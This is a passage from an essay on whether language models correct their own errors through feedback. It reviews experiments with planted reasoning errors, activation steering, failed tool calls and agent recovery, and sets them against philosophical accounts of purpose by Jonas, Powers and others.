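He added two checks. When he covered the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard, the subject could no longer hold it steady, but covering the other bars made no difference, so the subject was relying on seeing that bar. He also asked subjects to hold a bar in "some other position" of their own choosing, and they held it there just as steadily, so the position came from the subject and not from the apparatus.

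### Applying the test to a text

Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of the week and 1.2 times as much for overtime, so for 45 hours she earns 40 × 10 + 5 × 12, or $460. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let a model begin solving this problem, then changed the overtime multiplier in its partial solution from 1.2 to 1.5. If the rest of the solution had followed the altered text, it would have ended with 40 × 10 + 5 × 15, or $475.

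That figure is the prediction that step 3 requires. An answer of $460 would mean that the alteration did not affect the final answer, and an answer of, say, $490 would mean that the continuation had increased the error. In this case the solution reached an overtime rate of $15, then Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the problem gives a multiplier of 1.2, not 1.5, and recalculated the rate as $12.

Experimenters usually score such answers only as right or wrong, so the natural measure is a recovery ratio:

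recovery ratio = success rate after the disturbance / success rate without it

A ratio of 1 means that the disturbance had no effect on success. The ratio can be above 0 even for a model that corrects nothing, because some alterations are harmless, such as a wrong number that the solution never uses again. The experimenter therefore has to estimate how many alterations were harmless before treating a ratio above 0 as evidence of correction.

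### Two false positives

A model can reach $460 by ignoring the altered sentence and working out the problem again from the prompt. This makes it robust to the alteration, but not through feedback, because no error has modified its behaviour. The multiplications described earlier, in which models gave memorised products after faulty working, are probably examples of this.

Reasoning models can also appear to recover in this way. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that they often answer correctly even when someone has injected an error into their working. In one variant of the experiment, the working ends immediately after the error, so a correct answer cannot come from a later correction in the working. Comparing this variant with the ordinary one indicates how much the later working contributes.

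The other false positive is a return to typical text. If most solutions to a kind of problem use the same number, a model may return to that number whatever the prompt says. The experimenter can check for this as Powers did, by moving the goal. The table gives the expected answers from four kinds of model when the prompt and the altered text contain different overtime rates. It assumes that 1.5 is the typical rate, since "time and a half" is the usual American rule.

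| Rate in the prompt | Rate in the text | Follows the text | Returns to the typical rate | Ignores the text | Corrects the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.5 | $475 | $475 | $460 | $460 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | $475 | $475 | $475 | $475 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | $460 | $475 | $475 | $475 |

Llama's correction went from 1.5 to 1.2, away from the typical rate, so a pull towards ordinary text does not explain it. But the last two columns are identical, so no set of final answers to this problem can show whether the model corrected the text or ignored it.

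One way round this is to check the continuation for signs of the altered text. Llama's sentence rejects the figure 1.5, which appears only in the altered text, so the alteration must have affected what the model wrote. Another way is to choose a task in which the right continuation depends on the altered text. In the earlier example of three numbers that must add up to 10, a model that did not use the altered number would get the sum wrong.

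### Errors planted in reasoning

Silver and colleagues tested seven models on school-level math problems from the GSM8K dataset and competition problems from MATH-500. Each solution began with a 100-token stub. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, inserted an error into the stub, for instance by moving a decimal point, swapping multiplication for division, or changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". The model under test then continued from the altered stub as if it had written the stub itself. Llama 3.1 405B graded the final answers with access to the correct solutions.

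In the on-policy version, each model continued its own stubs. In the off-policy version, all seven models continued the same stubs, written by a different model. The table gives the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K and the recovery ratios calculated from them.

| Model | Undisturbed | Off-policy | Ratio | On-policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 8.8 | 0.10 | 10.8 | 0.12 |
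| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.2 | 0.10 | 9.3 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 16.3 | 0.18 | 12.1 | 0.13 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 24.0 | 0.25 | 66.4 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 46.4 | 0.48 | 43.1 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 39.0 | 0.41 | 41.8 | 0.44 |
| R1 (671B) | 96.4 | 87.0 | 0.90 | 89.3 | 0.93 |

Because the models share stubs, Command R7B's results give an estimate of how many planted errors were harmless. It solved 88% of the undisturbed problems but only 8.8% of the altered ones. It would have solved most of the problems whose errors were harmless, so no more than about a tenth of the errors can have been harmless. R1's ratio of 0.90 is far above that, as are the ratios of about 0.4 to 0.5 for Llama and Qwen. Command R7B and Nemo show no sign of correction beyond the harmless cases.

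That doesn't mean the smaller models had positive feedback, because right-or-wrong scoring treats $475 and $490 alike. It can't distinguish a model that carries an error through from one that adds to it. A single ratio also doesn't give the per-token chance of recovery in the compounding-error argument, but R1's result rules out a chance of zero.

QwQ, one of the two reasoning models, recovered well from errors in its own stubs but badly from errors in another model's. Silver and colleagues read its solutions and found that it started checking its work only if the stub resembled its usual style. How strongly it corrected therefore depended on the style of the text as well as on the error.

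The ratios were higher on MATH-500, at 0.98 for R1, 0.69 for Llama and 0.25 for Nemo. They are also harder to interpret because, by the same reasoning as before, up to a quarter of the errors may have been harmless.

Memory might explain some of the recoveries, since the GSM8K problems are public and a model may know the answers. Silver and colleagues also used GSM-Symbolic, which puts new details into GSM8K problems. R1's off-policy ratio fell from 0.93 on the matching originals to 0.78 on these variants, while Llama's rose from 0.50 to 0.57. So memory may have helped R1 a little, but it doesn't account for the general pattern.

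For the goal of a correct final answer, the results suggest strong negative feedback in R1 and weaker negative feedback in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Some of the solutions counted as recoveries return to the right number without comment, so the model may have ignored the altered text. It cannot have ignored the text in the solutions that explicitly correct it, such as one that gives the discount as 30%, "not 50%", and then recalculates. All seven models date from 2024 or January 2025. Another model wrote the errors, which Silver and colleagues acknowledge may have made them easier to detect than a model's own mistakes.

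### Newer tests of reasoning models

A larger experiment suggests that R1's result was not exceptional. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (February 2026) tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that every model could solve without interventions. They interrupted each model's reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, made one of seven changes to it, and let the model continue eight times. A model passed if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

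One problem asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 put in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times the original. If the number is N, then 500 + N = 9N − 12, so N is 64. The researchers inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. This contradicts the problem, in which nine times the number is 12 more, so the model had the information it needed to detect the error in its own prefix.

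The models passed nearly every time under most changes. Larger models did better, and early changes did more harm than late ones. Irrelevant or misleading insertions could make the working more than three times as long. This is some evidence against the first false positive, because we wouldn't expect a model that ignored an insertion to write more after it. But random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia also lengthened the working, so the amount of extra writing does not measure the size of an error.

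In the most revealing change, which introduced no error, von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the working so far, keeping its meaning. The continuations became shorter and less accurate. The paraphrases had removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", and the models then produced fewer of them. These phrases seem to help start the checking, so that models check less without them. This resembles QwQ's trouble with unfamiliar stubs.

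Natural mistakes are a harder test than planted ones. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measures how often models reach the right answer after at least one detected failure in their reasoning. Reasoning models did so in 23.0% of cases on a set of visual puzzles. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, they recovered two to three times as often as ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, ordinary models recovered more often than reasoning models, in 24.5% of cases. These rates are much lower than those for planted errors, but the two aren't directly comparable because models make most of their natural mistakes on problems that are hard for them, whereas von Recum and colleagues used only problems the models could already solve.

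A model may fail to correct an error because it produces no error signal or because it doesn't respond to one. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tried to separate these causes in four ordinary open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4). The models were poor at detecting their own errors while reasoning, but they turned away from wrong paths when the experimenters inserted tokens that expressed uncertainty. This suggests that they respond to an error signal but often fail to produce one. Even when told where the error was, however, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

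### Steering a model off its topic

All these experiments disturb the text, but in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) disturbed the network. They asked five models simple questions, such as how to organise a closet, and at every token they boosted a feature unrelated to the question. They set the strength of the boost so that first attempts at an answer averaged about 30 out of 100.

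In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probability while the experimenters boosted a feature for body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave an explanation of probability. A judging model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still mentioned Snell's law, which belongs to optics. The boost continued, and the correction didn't remove all of its effect.

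Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and the new attempt was better in about half of those, or 3.8% of the total. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, stayed below 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 trials. The restarts therefore depend on something going wrong, whereas the counterweights found in the ablation experiments act all the time.

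To test whether the network had detected the steering itself or the off-topic text the steering had produced, McKenzie and colleagues gave the openings of steered responses to the same model with the steering switched off.

| Condition | Responses that started again | New attempts that were better |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on throughout, same questions | 2–3% | About 50% |
| Steering off, off-topic opening supplied | 7–13.5% | About 95% |

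The text alone was enough to trigger a restart, and it did so more often without steering. This is good evidence that the error signal travels through the sampled tokens as they are added to the prefix. Steering also made restarts less successful.

A second control tested whether recent on-topic text is enough to keep the model on topic after a restart while the steering continues. The researchers compared three kinds of continuation, all under steering, for 447 successful restarts. Continuations with no opening text scored 8.7 on average. Those that followed an ordinary on-topic opening of the same length as the corrected passage averaged 30.4, and the model's own text after a restart averaged 54.5. On-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement over 8.7. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from processes inside the network. Selection may also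 contribute, because a restart entered the comparison only if it had improved the answer.

To look for such internal processes, McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic responses, and set them all to zero. Explicit restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, and successful ones from 3.8% to 2.8%. Disabling random features of similar activity gave a success rate of 4.2%, which is within the margin of error of the original 3.8%. So the 26 features contribute to restarts, but they don't form a simple detector of off-topic text. About half of them were no more active for off-topic text than for on-topic text, and disabling either group reduced successful restarts on a separate set of questions.

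Prompting had a much larger effect. When instructed to stop and get back on track after any drift off topic, Llama-3.3-70B started again in 31.7% of responses and improved in 14.8%. The instruction made the model try to correct more of its errors, but each attempt was about as likely to succeed as before. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on examples of self-correction had the same limitation.

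This is negative feedback toward the goal of answering the question asked, but Llama-3.3-70B, a model from December 2024, showed it in only a small share of responses. The measure may miss some cases, since it leaves out any return to the topic that the model made without saying so. The model returned to whichever of the 38 questions it had received, so it wasn't drifting back to one fixed subject. But the second false positive remains possible, because an on-topic answer is also the most typical reply to any of those questions. A prompt asking for an essay that gradually wanders off topic would separate the goal from the typical text.

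### Repeating a tool call that has just failed

When an agent's call to a tool fails, the program that runs the agent usually adds the failed call and the error message to the prefix and asks the model to continue. The error message ought to make the same call less likely. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured in August 2026 whether it does. If C is the context before the attempt, a the failed call and o the error message, the *corrective gain* is

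G(a) = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o))

where π is the probability that the model gives to writing the call and ⊕ again means "append". A positive G means that recording the failure made the call less likely, which is negative feedback for the goal of avoiding it. A negative G means that the record made the call more likely, which is positive feedback. The first term supplies the prediction that Powers's test needs, because it is the probability the call would keep if the record had no effect.

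Gumaan took correct calls and introduced mistakes that small models often make, such as leaving out an argument or writing a date in the wrong format. All six models, from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, had a negative gain. The log-probability of the failed call rose by an average of 17.38 nats (natural-log units), or 1.03 nats per token, which multiplies each token's probability by about 2.8.

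When the choice is limited to four calls (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the average probability of repeating the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The correct call also became more likely, since it shares most of its tokens with the failed one, but its probability rose much less.

The rise could come from the model copying the call, which is now in the prefix, from the meaning of the error message, or both. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with only a neutral confirmation that the system had recorded the call. The copying effect is the change caused by the call and the neutral message, and the effect of meaning is the further change caused by the real error message. The two effects add up to −G.

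| Model | Repeat probability before | After | Copying (nats) | Meaning (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 | 0.88 | 21.7 | 2.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.12 | 0.75 | 16.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.01 | 0.60 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.01 | 0.30 | 18.3 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 0.25 | 9.4 | 3.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.48 | 11.7 | 2.2 |

Copying accounts for 83% of the effect. The meaning of the message also had a slight effect in the wrong direction, perhaps because error messages tend to repeat the names of the tool and the argument. In a second experiment, three of the models had to repair short Python programs. There, the meaning of the error reports had a slight effect in the right direction, but copying far outweighed it.

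In another comparison, Gumaan came close to reversing the error signal by keeping the failed call in the prefix and changing only whether the message reported failure or success. A controller should respond very differently to the two messages. In five of the six models, their effects on repetition differed by less than 1 nat, and in most models the failure message made repetition slightly more likely than the success message did.

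Gumaan also let Qwen2.5-0.5B attempt 24 tasks freely under greedy decoding, with different ways of handling a failed call.

| After a failed call, the program | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Records the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Does the same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
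| Records both, but blocks the model from writing the call again | 8% | 42% |
| Deletes all record of the attempt | 80% | 33% |

In the last row, deleting the record of a failure raised repetition from 31% to 80%, although the main finding was that such a record encourages repetition. The results differ because the two experiments used different failures. In the first, Gumaan chose the failed calls, and the models were initially unlikely to write them. In the second, the failed call was the model's own first choice. Greedy decoding makes the same choice again in the same context, so deleting the record almost guarantees a repetition, while keeping it at least changes the context. The feedback from a recorded failure is therefore positive for a call the model would probably not have made, but for the model's own first choice, recording the failure led to less repetition than having no return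 path. With only 24 tasks, the differences in tasks solved are uncertain.

These results apply only to very small models. Within a family, the larger model had the weaker effect, mainly because it copied less. A straight line fitted to the six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against treating it as a prediction.

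### Silent errors in current agents

A failed tool call produces an error message, but many of an agent's mistakes do not. If an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line, for example, the system reports success. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 mistakes that agents had made on their own in customer-service, office and personal-app tasks. They restored the exact situation just after each mistake and let 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, continue from there.

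Before testing any model, the researchers checked whether each mistake was reversible. They demonstrated a fix for 57 mistakes, proved that 15 could not be undone, and could not settle the other 57. This meets the condition that an observer should assess error reduction only where the goal is reachable. A full recovery also required the agent to finish the task without damaging anything else and, where there was a user, to tell the user about the mistake. The best model recovered fully in 16% of cases without help and in 27% with repair instructions.

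The first false positive was common here. In the personal-app tasks, 84 continuations passed the ordinary test of success, so an observer who judged correction by task success would have counted them all as corrections. But 40 of them had left the original mistake in place, such as a duplicate payment.

Dokme and colleagues also varied how much they told the models about the mistake. In one group of tasks, telling a model that it had made a mistake, or even which action was wrong, barely changed the number of corrections. Explaining how to undo the damage raised it from 10 to 70 out of 228 attempts at fixable mistakes. An error signal alone was therefore not enough, because the models often failed to turn it into a suitable action. In the same tasks, ten of the 57 corrections that open-weight models made with the repair instructions came undone later in the run.

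Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, found something similar in agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They took successful runs, led the agent off course partway through, and tested whether it restored the earlier state. A screenshot can look right while a hidden file has changed, so they replayed the remaining actions of the original run and checked whether these still completed the task. Agents that carried on with the task seldom restored the state. When the researchers told a model to return to a particular earlier state and gave it a picture of that state, its success rate rose more than tenfold. The instruction and the picture gave the model a reference for the repair, which the original task had not specified.

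## Whether correcting errors amounts to having a goal

Even when an agent restores an earlier state, we cannot tell from its recovery rate whose goal the repair served. The goal might belong to the model, the person who wrote the prompt or the company that trained the model.

In the wage problem, a model's partial solution for Eliza's pay uses a multiplier of 1.5 where the prompt gives 1.2, but the model returns to the right answer of $460. Even if this is real correction, so that the strict reading applies, it remains open whether the model has the goal of reaching $460.

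### Jonas's argument

The philosopher Hans Jonas published *A Critique of Cybernetics* in 1953. His case against the 1943 paper runs as follows:

1. The paper defines a goal as a final condition. Everything that runs down reaches a final condition, so the definition covers far too much.
2. Adding feedback does not help. Feedback is a technical condition for carrying out purposes and does not constitute a purpose.
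3. When a person steers a torpedo from inside, the purpose belongs to the pilot, or to the commander who gave the order. If a steering mechanism replaces the pilot, the purpose does not pass to the mechanism or to the torpedo.
4. Cybernetics therefore confuses serving a purpose with having one.
5. Only beings with needs have goals, because only to them does success or failure matter.

Nahas, who defends a similar position, traces the distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic purpose to Aristotle and Kant. A knife's purpose is extrinsic because it comes from the knife's maker or user, while an organism's is intrinsic because the organism's own activity is directed at its growth and survival.

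### Things that run down

Jonas's complaint about final conditions is a fair objection to the broad reading. Barandiaran and Rama make a similar point about attractors, the states towards which a system tends. If a goal were simply an attractor, nothing could fail, and the main goal of every animal would be to die. They add that a goal stops motivating someone who has reached it, whereas attractors in general don't stop attracting once reached. The paraphrasing loop, for example, kept returning to its old wording.

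The strict reading excludes most such cases, since a stone rolling downhill does not respond to its distance from the valley floor. The compass needle is harder to exclude, because the force on it does vary with its deviation from north. Powers (1995), in *The Origins of Purpose*, separates such cases from control much as the 1943 paper did, by asking where the energy comes from. Someone who pushes a 100-gram ball 5 centimetres up the side of a bowl does about 0.05 joules of work, which is all the energy the ball has for rolling back. The same holds for a needle that someone turns away from north. A control system has its own energy supply, so it can turn a faint signal into a strong response, which Powers calls amplification, and it starts to oppose a disturbance well before the disturbance has done much work on it.

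Text generation also involves amplification. If an experimenter plants an error by changing one digit, the model may write fifty tokens of correction, powered by the data centre's electricity. The paraphrasing loop runs on the same electricity, so amplification distinguishes both cases from the ball in the bowl, but not error correction from settling into a repeated pattern.

### Feedback as a means

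Two of the 1943 paper's examples suggest that having a goal and correcting errors are different things. The cerebellar patient still wants to drink while failing to correct the hand's movement, and the frog goes after the fly with a strike it cannot correct. But both examples show a goal without working feedback, and Jonas needs a case of correction without a goal.

An experiment by Powers comes closer. He asked subjects at the screen with four moving bars to hold steady something other than the position of one bar. Most were baffled at first, but then found that they could keep two bars level with each other, three in a straight line, or the angle between three constant. With the one handle, they could control at least 16 such aspects of the display, but only one at a time. The path from output back to input did not determine the goal, because the handle, the bars and the links between them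 were the same in every case. The subject determined it by attending to one aspect and choosing a value for it.

For Powers, the missing part is the reference. It belongs to the control system, so a complete description of the loop would include the purpose. Jonas would see the reference as one more component and would deny that adding it gives the system a purpose.

### The manned torpedo

Jonas's torpedo example depends on an assumption about what the pilot contributes. Rosenblueth and his co-authors could say that the pilot sees the target, registers how far the torpedo is off course and steers accordingly. If nothing else matters, the mechanism that replaces the pilot contributes the same and the purpose stays on board. Readers who already think that purpose requires a living being will reject this, but the example gives them no new reason to, because it assumes what Jonas wants to prove.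 The pursuing car in the 1950 reply to Taylor has the same fault on the opposite side of the argument, since it relies on readers granting that replacing a driver with sensors makes no important difference.

The pilot and the mechanism could act differently if the target turned out to be a hospital ship. The pilot might turn away, because sinking a ship was only a means to a further end, such as winning a battle, while the mechanism would keep closing in. But an engineer could build a torpedo that recognises and avoids hospital ships, and Jonas meant his objection to hold however good the mechanism became.

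Another problem for the argument is that a pilot who attacks on a commander's orders serves the commander's purpose but still has a purpose too. Something that serves another's purpose may have goals of its own, as a sheepdog presumably does, or none, as with a gun. Jonas is right that nobody should infer the torpedo's purpose from its usefulness. But the 1943 paper did not make that inference, since it denied purpose to ordinary guns, which are also useful.

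### The restricted use of the word

Defenders of the 1943 paper can also reply that Jonas was attacking a claim it never made. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" restricts "teleological" to behaviour controlled by error and says nothing about a will inside the machine. The model that returns to $460 behaves teleologically in that sense, and Jonas could agree while insisting that the model wants nothing.

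This is a good defence of the definition, but anyone who relies on it has to give up the usual implications of the word "purpose". The model's correction of an error doesn't show that it cares about the answer or that a wrong answer would be bad for it. This is easy to forget because the 1943 paper appeals to voluntary action.

### Needs

Jonas's argument rests mainly on needs. He argues that a feedback machine exists whether or not it is running, whereas an organism exists only by staying active. An animal soon dies without food and air, so it has a stake in what its senses and muscles achieve. A torpedo has no such stake, and it destroys itself when it hits its target.

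The contrast between resting machines and busy organisms has exceptions. Tardigrades, microscopic animals, can dry out until their metabolism almost stops and revive years later when they get wet. It is also unclear how needs account for all human goals, since a hunger striker's goal directly opposes a bodily need.

Barandiaran and Rama account for such goals by extending the idea of need from bodies to habits. A habit maintains itself because each repetition strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it. They say a single habit is more like a parasite than a person, but a web of interdependent habits makes up an identity, which further actions can sustain or damage. In their example, a party guest wants ginger ale in a particular kind of glass and looks for it in the refrigerator, the pantry, a shop and a café. Water would have quenched the guest's thirst, but the drink also matters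 because it is part of the guest's identity.

The extension makes "need" much less definite and leaves unclear why a language model with a stable conversational manner does not have such a web. One difference is that a person's habits grow or fade with use, while a model's weights do not change when it replies. A model that kept learning from its own conversations would not differ in this way, though its habits would still not serve to keep a body alive.

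Jonas held that we recognise life because we are alive ourselves, and that an observer who knew only physics would see particles and no organisms. This may explain why people are confident that an animal has needs, but it gives them no method for finding out whether an unfamiliar machine has them.

### Where the reference comes from

Powers argued that organisms differ from machines in where their reference signals come from. Engineers draw a machine's reference signal as an input in their diagrams because a user sets it, as a householder sets a thermostat. An organism has no such input, because processes inside it set its reference signals. Powers wrote that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose."

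He gave two examples of how instructions and references can differ. A pilot may hold the artificial horizon above its centre mark while deliberately losing height. A helmsman may hold the compass several degrees east of the intended course to allow for a known deviation of magnetic north. An experimenter who had asked for a centred needle would record an error in both cases, even though the pilot and the helmsman are keeping the needle where they intend. The experimenter can only stop and persuade them to aim for something else.

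Yin agrees that internal references are the chief difference between organisms and existing man-made control systems. People can influence an animal's references only indirectly, for instance by depriving it of something essential. But Yin also calls the thermostat "a teleological machine". Together these claims give a position between Jonas's and the view that purpose is only correction, in which a thermostat pursues its user's goal. A 1959 paper reprinted in *Living Control Systems II* (1992), a collection of Powers's work, also treats all feedback systems as goal-seeking.

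Being inside the casing isn't enough to make a reference "internal", because a thermostat's setting is there too. Being inaccessible from outside isn't enough either. If a factory gave each thermostat a random setting and sealed the dial, no user could change the reference, but it would be odd to say that the thermostat now had a purpose of its own. A reference with outside causes may still be an organism's own, as with the hunger that evolution gave animals. Training shaped a model's references, but that does not by itself make them somebody else's.

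In his 1995 essay, which he called speculative, Powers tries to explain how references could arise without a user. He imagines populations of molecules that form and break up in a shared chemical soup and alter it with their products. If a population's products amplify a change in the soup, the conditions that allow the population to form soon disappear. If they oppose the change, those conditions last longer, and so does the population. Catalysts then strengthen the opposition by letting a small change set off a large reaction. Powers proposes that purpose and life began together in this way.

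He illustrates a chemical reference with a simulated enzyme system from 1986. The enzyme switches between active and inactive forms according to the balance of two substances. The amount of the first depends on how much end product there is, but the amount of the second, which acts as the reference, does not. Production slows when the first exceeds the second and speeds up when it falls short, so the product settles at the level that makes the two equal and stays there even if the supply of raw material varies tenfold.

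Powers's view is close to Jonas's here, because the first things Powers's molecules control are the conditions they need to keep existing. But Powers can explain this without assuming a prior interest in surviving, since the populations that lasted were the ones that protected those conditions.

### The view that feedback is enough

An essay in the newsletter Squishy Computer, from the time of GPT-4, takes the view most opposed to Jonas's. It argues that agency requires no desire, will or consciousness, and that "Feedback is all you need." On this view, a thermostat has a little agency. It cannot change its own goal, but it forms a larger loop with the person who can. A neutrophil, a white blood cell that chases bacteria, has more agency because its feedback networks adjust its goals as well as its movements. Taken literally, the slogan is too broad, since a howling microphone has feedback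 and no goal, but the essay's examples suggest that it means feedback that corrects errors.

This view is attractive partly because it applies the same standard to cells, thermostats and people, and treats them as differing only in degree. It also avoids having to decide whom a reference belongs to, because the agent's boundary can expand to include whoever set the reference.

The essay suggested that language models do not have agency while they run, because the feedback takes place in training, users interact with a fixed snapshot, and the loop over tokens stops when the reply is complete. These reasons do not fit the essay's own premise, since a thermostat's mechanism is also fixed and a torpedo's loop also ends. Models have since corrected planted errors within a single reply, so anyone who accepts the premise should now say that such a model has at least as much agency as a thermostat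 during the correction.

### Initiation, modulation and termination

Barandiaran and Rama require more than correction, and most of what they require is open to observation.

- *Initiation.* The goal shapes the behaviour from the start. A walker who comes across a 50-euro note was not walking towards it, but then bends down in order to pick it up.
- *Modulatory execution.* The agent compensates for disturbances and can change its strategy when something blocks the way.
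- *Meaningful termination.* After succeeding, the agent turns to something else that fits its other goals. After failing, it adjusts, tries another method or gives up in favour of another goal. Repeating the same failed action blindly counts against it.

The wage problem seems to meet the first two. The question shapes the solution from the first line, and restoring the multiplier to 1.2 compensates for a disturbance. Some models can also change strategy, for instance by dropping a muddled calculation and setting up an equation instead.

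Termination is less clear. The model stops after writing $460, but Barandiaran and Rama point out that a robot which halts at the end of a task may only have reached the end of its instructions. They find failure more revealing, and the model stops in the same way if it gives the wrong answer, $475. They regard this lack of response to failure as typical of machines. An agent with tools may receive evidence during the task that it has failed, so an observer can test for termination there too.

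Something can have a goal without achieving it. Barandiaran and Rama discuss a mistake infants make between about 8 and 12 months. An infant finds a toy several times at place A, watches an adult hide it at place B, and after a few seconds reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama still count the toy as the infant's goal. Infants change direction if someone moves the object they are reaching for, they look at the adults more after finding nothing, and psychologists report that some then try B.

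An experimenter could test a model in a similar way by giving it several wage problems that use 1.5 and then one that uses 1.2. If the model used 1.5 again, it might be following a habit, or it might be trying to answer correctly and failing. Its response to a later line that contradicted the result would help distinguish these explanations.

Even a system with all three features would not satisfy Barandiaran and Rama unless its goals arose from its own precarious self-maintenance. They accept that an artefact may be goal-directed, but hold that its designers and users assign the goal. A model could therefore pass every behavioural test on their list and still not meet their standard, because it is an artefact with goals assigned by people.

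### Whose goal the right answer is

| Account | Does the model have the goal of reaching $460? | Whose goal is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reading of the 1943 paper | Its behaviour is teleological with respect to $460 | The definition does not cover ownership |
| Squishy Computer's premise | Yes, in the way a thermostat has the goal of 20 degrees | The model's, or that of a loop including its users |
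| Powers | Only if it sets its own reference | Otherwise the user's |
| Jonas | No | The user's |
| Barandiaran and Rama | It is directed at the goal without having a purpose of its own | That of the users and developers who assigned it |
| Nahas | No | The user's, to which the model's answer contributes |

The verdicts in the first two rows depend on whether the model really corrects its errors, which experiments can establish. If a closer analysis showed that it had ignored the altered line and worked out the answer from scratch, neither verdict would hold for this case. The verdicts of Jonas and Nahas would stay the same.

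Powers's condition is harder to apply, because a prompt could set a model's target directly, as a dial does, or only request it. His subjects also followed instructions, but they could choose the bar's position themselves. Experimenters could look for a similar ability in a model.

One way is to prompt the model to continue from the altered line and leave any mistakes alone, so that correcting the error would go against the user's wishes. If the model goes on to $475, its reference follows the instruction. If it keeps restoring 1.2, the correction does not serve the user's request, though it may serve what the developers trained the model to do.

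A second experiment would copy Powers's request for "some other position". The experimenter asks the model for five numbers that add up to a total that it chooses but does not state. If the numbers add up to 30 under greedy decoding, the experimenter repeats the run, raises the second number by 3 and lets the program continue. If the last three numbers then fall by a combined 3, the model has compensated for the change to keep a total that nobody gave it. The total would have to be recoverable from the activations before the altered number, like the rhyme word at the start of a line, because the program recomputes everything after that point. The experimenter would also need many runs with different totals, since a model might return to 30 because it is a round number.

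Success in both experiments would strengthen the case that the reference was the model's own in Powers's sense. It would not persuade Jonas, who would also require the model to have something to lose. An agent that paid for its own computing with its earnings, and stopped running if it failed too often, might come closest to meeting that requirement. Its continued activity would depend on its success, as an animal's does. A follower of Jonas could object that the weights would survive on a disk, ready to run again, and that the agent would never have built or repaired any part of its own body. A dried tardigrade can also stop and start again, which is a reason to doubt the first objection but not the second.
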